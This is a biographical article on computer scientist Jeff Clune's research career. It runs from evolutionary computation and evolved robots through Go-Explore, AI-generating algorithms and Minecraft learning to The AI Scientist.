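# Jeff Clune's career: from evolutionary computation to UBC, Google DeepMind and Recursive

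## From philosophy to evolving robots: Michigan State and Cornell, 1999–2012

Jeff Clune is an American computer scientist who works on AI systems that keep improving by themselves. As of December 2026, he is a professor at the University of British Columbia (UBC) and a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. He is also a co-founder of Recursive, a company that set out in January 2026 to build self-improving AI. He came to the field from philosophy, and most of his early work borrows from evolutionary biology.

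An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with a population of candidates, such as programs or robot designs, and gives each a score, called its fitness. It keeps the better ones, copies them with small random changes and repeats, often for thousands of generations. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, each scaled by the strength, or weight, of its connection, and passes on a result. The weights determine what the network does, and either a learning procedure or an evolutionary algorithm can set them.

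Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using rewards. The more common supervised learning needs a huge amount of feedback, such as the correct action for every millisecond, which is rarely available in the real world, Clune told Vorwerck (2019) in *Advancing AI*, an interview on Uber's blog. An open-ended process keeps producing new and interesting things for as long as it runs. Clune's model for it is life on Earth. He told Gormely (2022), in *New Vector Faculty Member Jeff Clune’s quest to create open-ended AI systems*, that evolution has been producing new things for 3.5 billion years and still produces surprises, and that he wants to know whether a similar process could run on a computer. His later proposal for AI-generating algorithms, systems that learn how to produce more capable AI, grew out of that question.

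### The route into computer science

Clune earned a BA in philosophy from the University of Michigan in 1999. He has said he chose the subject because he thought philosophers "had the market cornered on thinking", but he grew frustrated that they could not test and improve their ideas. He was in Silicon Valley during the dot-com boom when he read a New York Times article about Hod Lipson, a robotics researcher at Cornell University. Lipson's lab had evolved robots in a simulator, without a human designer, and 3D-printed the best designs. The robots walked after the researchers plugged in motors.

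After a year and a half of travel, Clune wrote to Lipson and asked to join the lab. Lipson was willing, but Clune first had to get into Cornell's PhD programme, and his philosophy degree alone did not meet the minimum requirements. He told Vorwerck that he then contacted dozens of universities about a computer science PhD and that all of them refused him. He found an opening at Michigan State University, where a philosopher was working with people who used evolutionary algorithms to study how complexity evolves. The philosopher was probably Robert Pennock, who held posts in both philosophy and computer science there and co-wrote many of Clune's early papers.

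Clune enrolled for a master's degree in philosophy, took computer science courses on the side, and finished the degree in 2005. The CV on his website lists his first conference paper, on cheating among digital relatives, in 2004, so he was publishing in the field while still formally a philosophy student. Michigan State then admitted him to its computer science PhD, which he completed in 2010 under Charles Ofria. He spent that summer working with Ofria as a postdoctoral scientist at Michigan State's BEACON Center for the Study of Evolution in Action. He then called Lipson again, and this time he was able to join him.

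### Digital organisms

Much of the work in Ofria's group used Avida, a software platform in which small computer programs evolve. Each program, called a "digital organism," has a genome of instructions and reproduces by copying it line by line, with copying errors serving as mutations. Thousands of generations pass quickly, and an experimenter can rerun evolution from the same starting point fifty times with different chance events, which nobody can do with animals.

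In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) tested whether natural selection sets the mutation rate at its best level. That level lies between a rate too low to produce anything new and one so high that most offspring are damaged. Each run began with 3,600 identical organisms that had genomes of 100 instructions and could only copy themselves. An organism that evolved the ability to compute a rewarded logic function ran twice as fast, and so bred faster.

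The team first held the mutation rate fixed at each of 15 values, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome per generation, with 50 runs of about 15,000 generations at each. Populations with a rate of about 4.6 ended up fittest. The team then let the rate itself evolve, starting well above or below that value. Both sets of populations finished far below the best rate, and those that started above it passed through it on the way down. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, mean final fitness was 14.45 at the best fixed rate, against 4.61 and 1.23 where the rate could evolve, a gap of roughly ten orders of magnitude or more.

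To find out why, the team pitted organisms with the best long-term mutation rate against otherwise identical ones that never mutated. The non-mutators drove their rivals extinct within 40 generations in all 50 runs. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and the harm is immediate, while the occasional benefit comes later. Clune and colleagues then built a simpler world in which they could control the "fitness landscape", the map from genomes to fitness. The mutation rate evolved close to the best value when a lineage could improve step by step or had only a narrow dip in fitness to cross, but it fell orders of magnitude too low when the lineage had to become much less fit before it could improve.

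Engineers will often get better results on hard problems with a high fixed mutation rate than with a self-adjusting one. More generally, selection favours traits that help immediately, so a trait that helps only in the long run may need some other cause. Clune's later work on modularity depends on this idea.

### Generative encodings and HyperNEAT

Clune's doctoral thesis, *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks with Generative Encodings*, dealt with a different obstacle, the size of the networks. The obvious way to evolve a neural network is a direct encoding, in which the genome lists every weight separately. This works for small networks, but in large ones the list gets long, and evolution has to rediscover the same useful pattern in every part of the network that needs it. About 25,000 genes are enough for a human body of trillions of cells because the body reuses the same genetic instructions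 in many places. In a generative encoding, the genome is likewise a compact set of rules that produces a whole design.

HyperNEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and collaborators had devised, is an encoding of this kind for neural networks. It works like this:

1. The experimenter lays out the network's units on grids, so that every unit has coordinates.
2. The genome is a small function, itself a little network of mathematical operations such as sines and Gaussians (bell curves).
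3. For each possible connection, the program feeds this function the coordinates of the two endpoints, (x1, y1) and (x2, y2). The number that comes out is the weight.
4. The finished network gets a score on its task, and evolution changes the small function, never the individual weights.

A network that links every unit in a 5 × 5 input grid to every unit in a 5 × 5 output grid has 25 × 25 = 625 weights. A direct encoding stores all 625 and mutates them one at a time. With HyperNEAT, the genome might be as short as w = exp(−(x1 − x2)²), where x1 and x2 are the columns of the two linked units. This formula gives a weight of 1 between units in the same column, about 0.37 between units one column apart and almost 0 between units farther apart. If the columns are numbered from −2 to 2 and a mutation flips the sign of x2, the strongest links run from each column to its mirror image on the other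 side. That single mutation produces left-right symmetry across the whole network, while a direct encoding would need hundreds of separate mutations to make the same change.

However, the method relies on the problem having such patterns. Clune, Stanley and colleagues measured how much in their 2011 paper *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* ("indirect" is another word for generative). Their most realistic test was to evolve a running gait for a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints. Earlier researchers had often needed to break this problem up by hand, for instance by evolving a controller for one leg and copying it to the others, but HyperNEAT worked without this step. All of its best gaits were coordinated, mostly bounds in which the four legs moved together, and one of the winning genomes used 26 links to specify a network of 800 links.

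The team then made the robot less regular by giving some joints a fixed error of up to 2.5 degrees. HyperNEAT beat both direct encodings in the comparison when at most one joint was faulty, but fell behind them when 8 or 12 were. The weakness was clearer in a simpler test, where evolution had to reproduce a target set of weights, some identical and the rest random. When 90% were identical, HyperNEAT found the repeated value early but failed to produce the exceptions over hundreds of generations.

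The paper's remedy is a hybrid called HybrID, in which HyperNEAT sets the broad pattern and a direct encoding adjusts individual weights. It matched HyperNEAT on regular problems and did better on problems with some irregularity. The authors suggest that learning during life may make the same kind of adjustments in animals.

### Cornell: the price of a connection

Clune was a postdoctoral fellow in Lipson's lab from 2010 to 2012 and a visiting scientist there until 2013. A $123,000 National Science Foundation fellowship in biology paid for part of this time. This was unusual support for someone with degrees in philosophy and computer science, but it suited the work, since the best-known result of the period answers a biological question.

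Brains and gene networks are modular, meaning they consist of densely linked clusters with few links between them. Modular designs are easier to adapt because one part can change without upsetting the rest, but this benefit is long-term, and selection for long-term benefits is weak. The leading explanation was that modularity evolves when environments keep changing in ways that recombine the same subproblems, and nobody knew how common such environments are. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested whether modularity could instead be a by-product of saving on connections, which take resources to build and run. Neuroscientists had suggested this idea as early as 1899.

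They evolved networks to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and right halves of an eight-pixel "retina". They selected one group of populations for correct answers alone, and the other for both correct answers and shorter connections, measured by the sum of the connections' squared lengths. Connection length counted in selection only a quarter of the time, so that accuracy still mattered more. Each group had 50 trials of 25,000 generations.

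| Median result | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Generations to adapt to the "either side" task | 65 | 3 |

Q compares the number of links inside clusters with the number a random network would have. The inputs from the left and right halves fell into separate modules in 56% of the trials with a cost and in none of the trials without one. The last row comes from a second experiment, in which Clune and colleagues took networks that had solved the first task and switched the task to detecting patterns on either side instead of both.

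Surprisingly, the extra burden made the networks more accurate. The researchers' tentative explanation is that evolution has fewer numbers to tune when there are fewer connections. They also ruled out some more mundane explanations. Adding a random second score did not produce the effect, and neither did mutations that removed connections ten times as often as they added them.

It is unclear how much of nature's modularity connection costs explain. The retina task splits into two halves, and on a task that did not split, a connection cost still raised modularity, but by less. The evidence that organisms limit their wiring is good for nerves and blood vessels but much weaker for gene networks. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), a follow-up from Clune's group, found that connection costs also lead to modules nested within modules. In 2019 the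 International Society for Artificial Life named the 2013 paper its Outstanding Publication of the Decade for 2004–2014.

### Soft robots

The other prize-winning Cornell paper was closer to what had drawn Clune to Lipson. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims had evolved virtual creatures out of rigid blocks, and nearly twenty years later the field's creatures looked no more complex. In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, with Clune and Lipson as senior authors, suspected that the rigid parts and the encodings were the cause.

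They built simulated robots from small cubes, typically within a 10 × 10 × 10 space. The four materials were two kinds of muscle that swelled and shrank in opposite rhythm, a soft tissue, and a stiff one like bone. The genome was a small function like those in HyperNEAT, which took the position of each cube and determined whether the cube was present and what it was made of. They compared this with a direct encoding that stored 5,000 separate values per robot. Fitness was the distance covered in ten muscle cycles, and they ran each setup 35 times for 1,000 generations.

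The generative encoding produced much better robots than the direct encoding. It created large patches of a single material, so that a whole block of muscle contracted together, and the robots galloped, inched along like caterpillars or hopped. The direct encoding scattered materials among cubes that pulled against one another, and its robots barely improved over the whole run, so soft materials alone were not enough. Adding a second material and then a third made the robots faster, but adding a fourth, stiff material made no significant difference. Cheney and colleagues also challenged several scientists to design a fast robot by hand from the same parts. None of their designs beat the evolved robots, though the group was too small for this to be firm evidence.

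It is hard to settle whether these creatures surpassed Sims's, because the field had no agreed measure of complexity or naturalness. The authors posted videos and asked readers to judge. The robots were also simulated, and the one physical soft robot the authors could cite, from earlier work, moved only inside a pressure chamber. Even so, in 2023 the paper won the SIGEVO Impact Award, which goes to one highly cited paper from the GECCO conference on evolutionary computation ten years earlier.

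The paper suggested that rewarding distance alone might be limiting the search, and it recommended algorithms that look for variety. One was MOLE, which Mouret and Clune had developed and which the modularity study used to find the best network at every combination of cost and modularity.

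## Professor at Wyoming and founding member of Uber AI Labs, 2013–2019

Clune joined the University of Wyoming in 2013 as an assistant professor of computer science and founded the Evolving AI Lab there. He received tenure early, in 2017, and was Harris Associate Professor until 2019. From 2015 he also worked in industry, first at the startup Geometric Intelligence and then at Uber. He told Vorwerck that by 2019 he was getting emails almost every week like the one he had once sent to Lipson.

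In 2015 the National Science Foundation gave Clune a CAREER award, a grant for junior faculty, worth $507,465. A year later the International Society for Artificial Life gave him its Distinguished Young Investigator Award. According to his CV, every student, postdoc and untenured professor in the field was eligible.

### MAP-Elites and the damaged robot

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm tends to end up with one good design and its close relatives. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune developed as a simpler alternative to MOLE, instead collects the best design it can find of every kind, which makes it a quality-diversity algorithm. The user first chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the possible combinations into a grid of cells. The grid serves as an archive, and the program fills it as follows:

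1. It creates some random designs, tests them, and puts each in the cell that matches its features.
2. It picks one of the stored designs at random, copies it and changes the copy slightly.
3. It tests the copy and works out which cell the copy belongs in. The copy stays if that cell is empty or if it beats the design already there.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, often millions of times.

A changed copy of a light robot may be heavier and take over a different cell from its parent's. Useful features therefore spread from one kind of design to another, which makes searching for all the kinds at once much quicker than searching for each separately.

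*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used such an archive to help a robot recover from damage. Nature published the paper in 2015 and put it on the cover. Antoine Cully and Mouret designed the study, and Clune helped analyse the results and write them up. Damaged robots usually had to diagnose the fault and choose from a list of prepared responses, which worked only if the engineers had foreseen the fault. With most methods, learning a new way of walking from scratch took hours.

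The robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers determined its gait. The researchers sorted gaits into an archive by the share of time each leg spent on the ground, in steps of 25%, which gave 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. In about two weeks on one computer, MAP-Elites tried 40 million gaits on a simulated, undamaged robot and found a gait for roughly 13,000 of the cells.

When the real robot is damaged, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures how fast it actually goes. It then corrects its predictions for similar gaits too. After a single test, and ignoring measurement error, the rule comes to this:

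new prediction = simulated speed + similarity × (measured speed − simulated speed of the tested gait)

Similarity is 1 for the tested gait and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose the simulated speeds are 0.30 metres per second for gait A, 0.29 for the similar gait B and 0.25 for the very different gait C. The robot breaks a leg that A relies on, tries A and reaches only 0.05, which is 0.25 below the prediction. If the similarity of B to A is 0.8, the prediction for B drops by 0.20 to 0.09. The prediction for C hardly changes, so the robot tries C next, having ruled out B and other gaits similar to A with a single test. The full method combines the results of all the tests and favours gaits whose speed is still uncertain. The robot stops once a gait it has tried reaches 90% of the best speed predicted for any gait.

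In separate tests, Cully and colleagues shortened one leg, cut the power to one, removed one, and removed two. A standard hand-designed gait slowed from 0.24 metres per second on the intact robot to between 0.03 and 0.05 on the damaged one. The gaits the robot found itself had median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24. It typically found one in 8 trials and about a minute, and most runs took between 3 and 16 trials. The archive was essential, since the same kind of search run directly on the 36 numbers found no working gait.

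The quick recovery depends on two weeks of simulation beforehand, although all robots of the same design can share one archive. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018), Mouret acknowledged that MAP-Elites needs many tests and proposed a version that needs fewer. In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), he and Clune had called their data preliminary and asked readers not to draw firm conclusions about the algorithm's performance.

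### Images that fool neural networks

Clune's group also used MAP-Elites to study image recognition. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved pictures and scored them with a trained neural network. Each class of object the network could recognise had its own cell. The program made a random change to a picture, scored it with the network, and stored it in the cell of any class for which the network's confidence was higher than for any earlier picture.

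The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures. They tried a direct encoding, which started from random noise, and a generative one like HyperNEAT's, which computed each pixel's colour from its position. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already evolved recognisable pictures with the generative encoding by choosing the ones they liked.

Instead, evolution produced static and abstract patterns that the networks classified with near certainty. A network trained on handwritten digits gave 99.99% confidence to images that looked nothing like digits, and with the direct encoding this took fewer than 50 generations. AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image that scored at least 99%. With the generative encoding, the median reached 88.11%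 after 5,000 generations, about as high as for real photographs.

Many of the patterns did contain some features of the object. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had orange and the blue of water. The researchers' leading explanation was that these networks learn only what separates one class from another. If a network can tell baseballs from the other 999 classes by their stitching, it doesn't have to learn what a whole baseball looks like, and it can assign high confidence to an image unlike anything in its training data.

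Nguyen and colleagues tried adding the fooling images to the training data under a separate label. They did this 15 times in a row with the digit network, and each time evolution produced new images that fooled it. It worked better for the network trained on photographs, where the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images in the "fooling" class, so it had at least partly learned to recognise the style of the encoding. Averaging the predictions of three different networks did not solve the problem either, as evolution still produced images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

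Other researchers had recently shown that a change too small for people to see could make a network mislabel a photograph, for instance calling a lion a library. The fooling images showed that networks could also mislabel pictures that people can't recognize as anything. Clune and his co-authors warned that someone might use such images to get past a face-recognition camera. They also entered some of the images in a selective competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, where they were accepted and displayed.

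Clune calls this research "AI neuroscience" because it investigates what a trained network has learned. His other papers from the Wyoming years include *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), *Neural modularity helps organisms evolve to learn new skills without forgetting old skills* (2015), and a 2018 paper on identifying wild animals in photographs from automatic cameras.

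### Geometric Intelligence and Uber AI Labs

Geometric Intelligence was trying to develop machine learning that needed less data, using ideas from cognitive science. In December 2016 Uber bought it for an undisclosed price and used it to create a research group, Uber AI Labs. The two-year-old startup had 15 staff and had never published research or offered a product, according to Fortune (2016). Its chief executive, the New York University psychologist Gary Marcus, became the lab's director.

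Reports differ on who founded the startup. Metz (2016), in *Uber Buys a Mysterious Startup to Make Itself an AI Company*, named Marcus and Zoubin Ghahramani, a machine learning professor at Cambridge. Robotics 24/7's *Uber Launches AI Lab, Buys Geometric Intelligence* also lists Kenneth Stanley, the co-inventor of HyperNEAT, and the neurolinguist Douglas Bemis. Clune, whom neither report lists as a founder, joined the startup in 2015 as a senior leader. He became a founding member of Uber AI Labs and later a senior research manager there.

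Uber wanted better ways to match drivers with passengers and new techniques for self-driving cars. Clune's team worked on more basic problems in reinforcement learning, collaborating daily with Stanley's team and the researcher Joel Lehman. One early result was *Deep neuroevolution* (2017), a paper on training large neural networks with evolutionary algorithms.

In July 2019 the White House gave Clune the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE), the US government's highest honour for researchers beginning independent careers. He told Vorwerck that the award belonged just as much to Mouret and Lipson.

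### Go-Explore

Reinforcement learning works badly when rewards are rare. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to get past traps and collect keys to make progress, so a program that acts at random hardly ever scores. A common approach was to give the program a bonus for reaching new places. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), which Clune co-wrote and Nature published in 2021, argued that two problems limited such methods.

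They called one of them detachment, in which a program finds a promising area, explores elsewhere, and loses the ability to return. The other, derailment, happens when a program's exploratory moves on the way back to a promising place stop it from getting there. If a ledge is 100 correct moves away and the program makes a random move 5% of the time, it will complete the route without a random move in only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its attempts.

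Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places it has reached and returns to one of them before exploring further. It shrinks each screen image to a coarse greyscale picture and groups screens that then look the same into one place, called a cell. It selects a cell, favouring promising ones, and returns to it by restoring a saved state of the game. It then makes 100 random moves and adds any new cells to the archive. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, it replaces the old route. The archive is similar to the one in MAP-Elites, but it holds places in a game instead of kinds of design.

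The product of this phase is a list of moves, which would fail if anything in the game changed. In a second phase, the researchers therefore used the best routes as demonstrations to train a neural network, and added random disturbances to the game so that the network had to cope with them. These are the mean scores on the two hardest games:

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
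| Best earlier system | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, using screen images | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, using features chosen by people | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Same features, without restoring saved states | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The features in the last two rows were the player's room and position, plus the level and the keys held in Montezuma's Revenge. With these features, Go-Explore beat the human world record of 1.2 million in that game. Without them, it still scored almost four times as high as the best earlier system. Go-Explore also beat the average human on all 11 Atari games that the researchers studied closely. These games were known for difficult exploration or were ones where earlier systems still scored below humans. Another system, Agent57, had just passed human scores on all the Atari games, but Ecoffet and colleagues pointed out that its tests were easier because they mostly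 lacked random disturbances.

Go-Explore restores saved games during training, which a person playing the game cannot do, and neither can a robot that has just fallen over. Clune and his co-authors answered the objection that this is a kind of cheating by pointing out that researchers already train most such systems in simulators that can save and restore their state, and that the finished networks play the game normally. They also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only if it succeeded. A standard learning algorithm found no rewards in a billion frames of training, while Go-Explore's trained networks succeeded in 99% of trials.

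The more convincing reply is the version in the last row of the table, which never restores a state. It trains a network to travel to a given cell by following the best known route one cell at a time. This version still beat average humans and earlier systems on both games, so the principle works without saved states. However, with the same features, the program scored about 18 times higher on Montezuma's Revenge when it could restore states, although the version that could not was still improving when its runs ended. The authors tested the version that could not restore states only with features chosen by people.

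### AI-generating algorithms and POET

Go-Explore still needed people to choose the game. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed reaching general AI, roughly meaning AI at least as smart as humans, by automating nearly everything, including the choice of what to learn. He argued that most researchers were on a "manual path", inventing the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and assuming that somebody would eventually put them together. He listed dozens of existing blocks, such as attention mechanisms and kinds of memory, and expected that many more were missing. He thought the blocks would also interact unpredictably, and that combining them might take a huge team many years, like the Apollo programme.

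His alternative was an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which would learn how to produce general AI. One argument for it came from the history of computer vision. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand, then designed features such as edge detectors and let a program learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let networks learn everything, which worked better. The other argument was that such a process has already worked once, since Darwinian evolution started with simple replicators and produced the human mind.

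The proposal has three "pillars":

1. Learned architectures: a search algorithm decides how to wire up the neural network, instead of an engineer. Clune's earlier work on modular and regular networks fits here.
2. Learned learning algorithms: training on many tasks makes a network better at learning new ones. For example, a method called MAML looks for starting weights from which a network can learn any task of a certain type in a few steps.
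3. Generated training environments: the system creates its own tasks, at a difficulty that suits what it can already do.

Clune thought the third was the hardest and the least studied. Programs that learn by playing against themselves had mastered Go, but playing Go will not teach a program to drive or write poetry. Rewarding the system directly for intelligence would not help either. He borrowed an example from Stanley and Lehman, in which someone tries to breed intelligent life from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. All the bacteria would fail, so there would be no basis for choosing among them. Clune preferred an open-ended algorithm that keeps generating new challenges along with their solutions, and he hoped that general intelligence would eventually be one of those solutions.

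His example was the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), which he had developed at Uber with Rui Wang, Lehman and Stanley. They tested it on simulated two-legged robots that had to cross obstacle courses (Wang, Lehman et al., 2019). POET starts with an easy course and one neural network that controls the robot. Once the network does well enough, POET makes a slightly different copy of the course, perhaps with a wider gap or a taller tree stump. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too hard for all the current networks nor too easy for any of them. A copy of the network that does best on the new course then starts training there, while the older networks keep training on their own courses.

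POET also moves networks between courses. A network often gets stuck with a poor way of walking, and one trained on a different course may do much better in its place. Clune calls this "goal switching" and compares it to the microwave oven, which came from work on radar rather than from attempts to heat food faster. Because nobody can predict which course will teach a useful skill, POET trains networks on many at once.

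POET won a best paper award at the GECCO conference in 2019, but it is only a small step towards the third pillar. It could vary only the hills, gaps and stumps, so it could never produce a door, a lake or a game of chess. In a 2020 follow-up, *Enhanced POET*, the group acknowledged that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. Clune also had no settled answer for which new environments are worth keeping. He suggested choosing those where skills from earlier environments help and there is still something to learn, but expected that this would need a lot more work.

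The main objection to AI-GAs is that they may need too much computing power. Evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, so its success does not show that a version small enough to run on computers would work. Clune acknowledged that his approach might need orders of magnitude more computing power than existed in 2019, and that this gave the manual path an advantage. He answered that computing power was growing exponentially and that, historically, simple methods able to use more of it had tended to win. He also predicted that researchers could work out what had made evolution successful and leave out most of the computation. This prediction is the weaker argument, because nobody knew which parts of evolution were essential.

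Clune thought an AI-GA would more likely than not reach general AI before the manual path did, but said he was very uncertain. He also said the AI-GA approach was more dangerous. For the near to middle term, he expected the manual path to produce better and more useful systems.

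## OpenAI, UBC and Google DeepMind, 2020–2026

Clune moved to OpenAI in early 2020 to lead a research team. He told Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review that his idea of using AI to create AI was in line with much of what the company believed. A few months later OpenAI hired most of his old Uber team as well, according to Heaven's *Getting AI to create itself* (2021). From 2021 he held several posts at once:

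| Post | Years |
|---|---|
| Research team leader, OpenAI | 2020–2022 |
| Associate professor, UBC | 2021–2024 |
| Canada CIFAR AI Chair, Vector Institute | 2021 or 2022 to present |
| Senior research advisor, Google DeepMind | 2023–2025 |
| Professor, UBC | 2024 to present |

The chair comes from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. CIFAR's profile of him, *Jeff Clune*, dates the appointment to 2021, while Clune's CV gives 2022, the year he joined Vector's faculty, and lists a renewal in 2026. In 2022 the US National Academy of Sciences made him a Kavli Fellow, an honour for young scientists it regards as future leaders. In 2024 he received a Killam Accelerator Research Fellowship, which gave him research money and a year free of teaching, together worth 110,000 Canadian dollars.

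### Learning Minecraft from videos

Go-Explore was one way to deal with rare rewards. Clune's team at OpenAI tried another in Minecraft, a game where players gather materials and make things from them. A skilled player usually needs more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to make a diamond pickaxe. Even collecting a log from a tree directly in front of the player takes 60 attack actions in a row. A program that randomly chose to attack half the time would manage this once in 2⁶⁰ attempts, or roughly a billion billion.

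Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, therefore had a neural network learn from people first. Language models learn from text by predicting the next word, which is already there in the text. A Minecraft video shows the screen but not the keys the player pressed, so a network has no actions to copy. The team filled them in as follows:

1. They paid people to play and recorded every keypress and mouse movement. On 1,962 hours of these recordings they trained a labeller, a network that looks at the frames before and after a given moment and works out what the player did.
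2. They collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet and filtered out unsuitable parts, such as those with logos or the player's face on the screen. This left about 70,000 hours, or eight years, and the labeller marked up all of it with actions.
3. They trained a second network to imitate the players by predicting each action from the frames so far. This took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.
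4. They trained it further on videos of the first minutes of a game.
5. They finished with reinforcement learning, using a smaller version of the network. It played about 1.3 million ten-minute games and received a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe.

Labelling is easier than playing because the labeller can use later frames. If the character is in the air a moment later, for example, someone has just pressed jump. The labeller estimates p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T), the probability of action a at moment t given all T frames of a clip, while the player estimates p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) from the frames up to that moment. On the same recordings, the labeller was about 100 times more data-efficient than a network that predicted actions without later frames. It predicted 90.6% of keypresses correctly on recordings it had not been trained on. Further tests suggested that as little as 100 hours of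 recordings might be enough, at an estimated cost of about $2,000, whereas tens of thousands of hours would have cost millions.

Imitation alone produced a network that could chop down trees, make planks and occasionally build a crafting table, though it built only 0.19 tables an hour against 5.44 for the paid players. Reinforcement learning without any imitation earned almost no reward. If the team skipped the early-game videos, the network got as far as making furnaces but never smelted iron. It also tended to forget skills before it had a chance to use them, so the team penalised it for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. With all the steps in place, these were the success rates in ten-minute games:

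| Item obtained | Trained network | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamonds | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The network obtained each item up to diamonds at least as often as people did, but made the diamond pickaxe only about a fifth as often. Still, Clune and his colleagues knew of no earlier program that had made one. Other programs had found diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute games, using simplified controls, whereas this one used an ordinary mouse and keyboard interface. People still had to choose which items earned a reward, and could not simply tell the network what to make.

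Clune was one of nine authors and one of the four people who started the project. He has said the idea came from a conversation with Bowen Baker. Joost Huizinga and Adrien Ecoffet, who had developed Go-Explore with Clune at Uber, were also on the team.

### Human data as a fourth pillar

The main objection to AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) was the computing power they might need. By 2023 Clune had added training on human data as a fourth pillar to the original three. In his lecture slides, *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Clune asks whether AI-GAs are possible without a planet-sized computer and answers yes, because "AI sees further by standing on the shoulders of giant human datasets". A system trained on recordings of people playing, driving and using computers does not have to discover these skills from scratch.

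Clune thinks human data speeds up an AI-GA, but that an AI-GA could in principle do without it. A system without human data would take much longer, but might develop a kind of intelligence less like ours. He also thinks human data is not enough by itself. Nobody has yet written down a cure for cancer, so a system will probably have to run experiments and learn from them to find one.

This makes the proposal more practical but weakens the contrast with the "manual path". Foundation models, large models trained on broad human data, are mostly the work of engineers who chose the architecture and training method by hand. The argument from evolution is also less direct, since evolution started without human data.

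Human data also helped answer how to choose new tasks worth learning, a question POET had left open. Measuring progress isn't enough, because a program can always make progress by memorising more digits of pi. In a project called OMNI, Clune, Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley gave a language model a list of tasks a program could already do and asked which others would be interestingly different. The model was trained on human writing that reflects much of what people find interesting, so nobody had to write a formula for it. In a simulated kitchen, the program learned more tasks this way than when tasks were chosen by learning progress alone.

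A follow-up, OMNI-EPIC, has the language model write the code for new environments and for checking whether a program has succeeded. Code can in principle describe any environment, not just obstacle courses like POET's, though the range still depends on what the model can write and what the computer can simulate.

### Genie and SIMA at DeepMind

Clune became an advisor to DeepMind in 2023 and kept his professorship. Neither his CV nor CIFAR's profile describes his duties at DeepMind, but he co-authored several large projects there.

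Genie generates environments without anyone writing code for them. It turns a text description, picture or sketch into a world that responds to the user's actions, like a video game. It learned to do this from online videos that weren't labeled with the actions taken in them. The paper won a best paper award at the ICML machine learning conference in 2024. According to Clune's CV, the self-driving car company Waymo uses a later version, Genie 3, as a training simulator.

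SIMA is an agent, a program that takes actions to reach a goal. It follows instructions in ordinary language in many virtual worlds. Clune's slides show SIMA following instructions to go through the left, centre or right door in a world that Genie 2 had generated. Clune saw Genie as a source of endless training environments, and SIMA and Video PreTraining as ways to give agents a head start in them.

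He was one of many contributors to these projects. The Vector Institute's profile of him lists 32 authors for Genie 2.

### The AI Scientist

Clune calls science "the ultimate open-ended domain". In 2024 researchers at UBC, the Tokyo company Sakana AI and the University of Oxford released The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine learning research from the first idea to a finished paper. In March 2026 *Nature* published a fuller account, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues). Chris Lu had the original idea. Clune gave overall guidance, oversaw the application for ethics approval and evaluated papers the system wrote. The project was separate from his work for DeepMind.

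The system works in four phases:

1. A language model proposes ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and stores them in a growing archive. It searches the scientific literature and drops ideas that are too close to existing work.
2. It writes code and runs experiments. The first version needed a working program from people as a starting point. A later version starts from nothing and tries many variants in parallel, repairing some that crash and refining those that work. It goes from a basic test to tuning, then to the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method to see what each contributed.
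3. It fills in a blank conference template with text and graphs, and searches for papers to cite.
4. An "Automated Reviewer" writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject it.

One paper takes the later version between several hours and more than 15 hours.

Lu and colleagues compared the Automated Reviewer with human reviewers, using real conference decisions. On papers from 2025, too recent to be in the model's training data, its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as the human figure. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, and those rates differed greatly between the Automated Reviewer and people. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for people, who were much more likely to reject papers that should have been accepted. The comparison is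 only approximate because the human figures came from a different conference.

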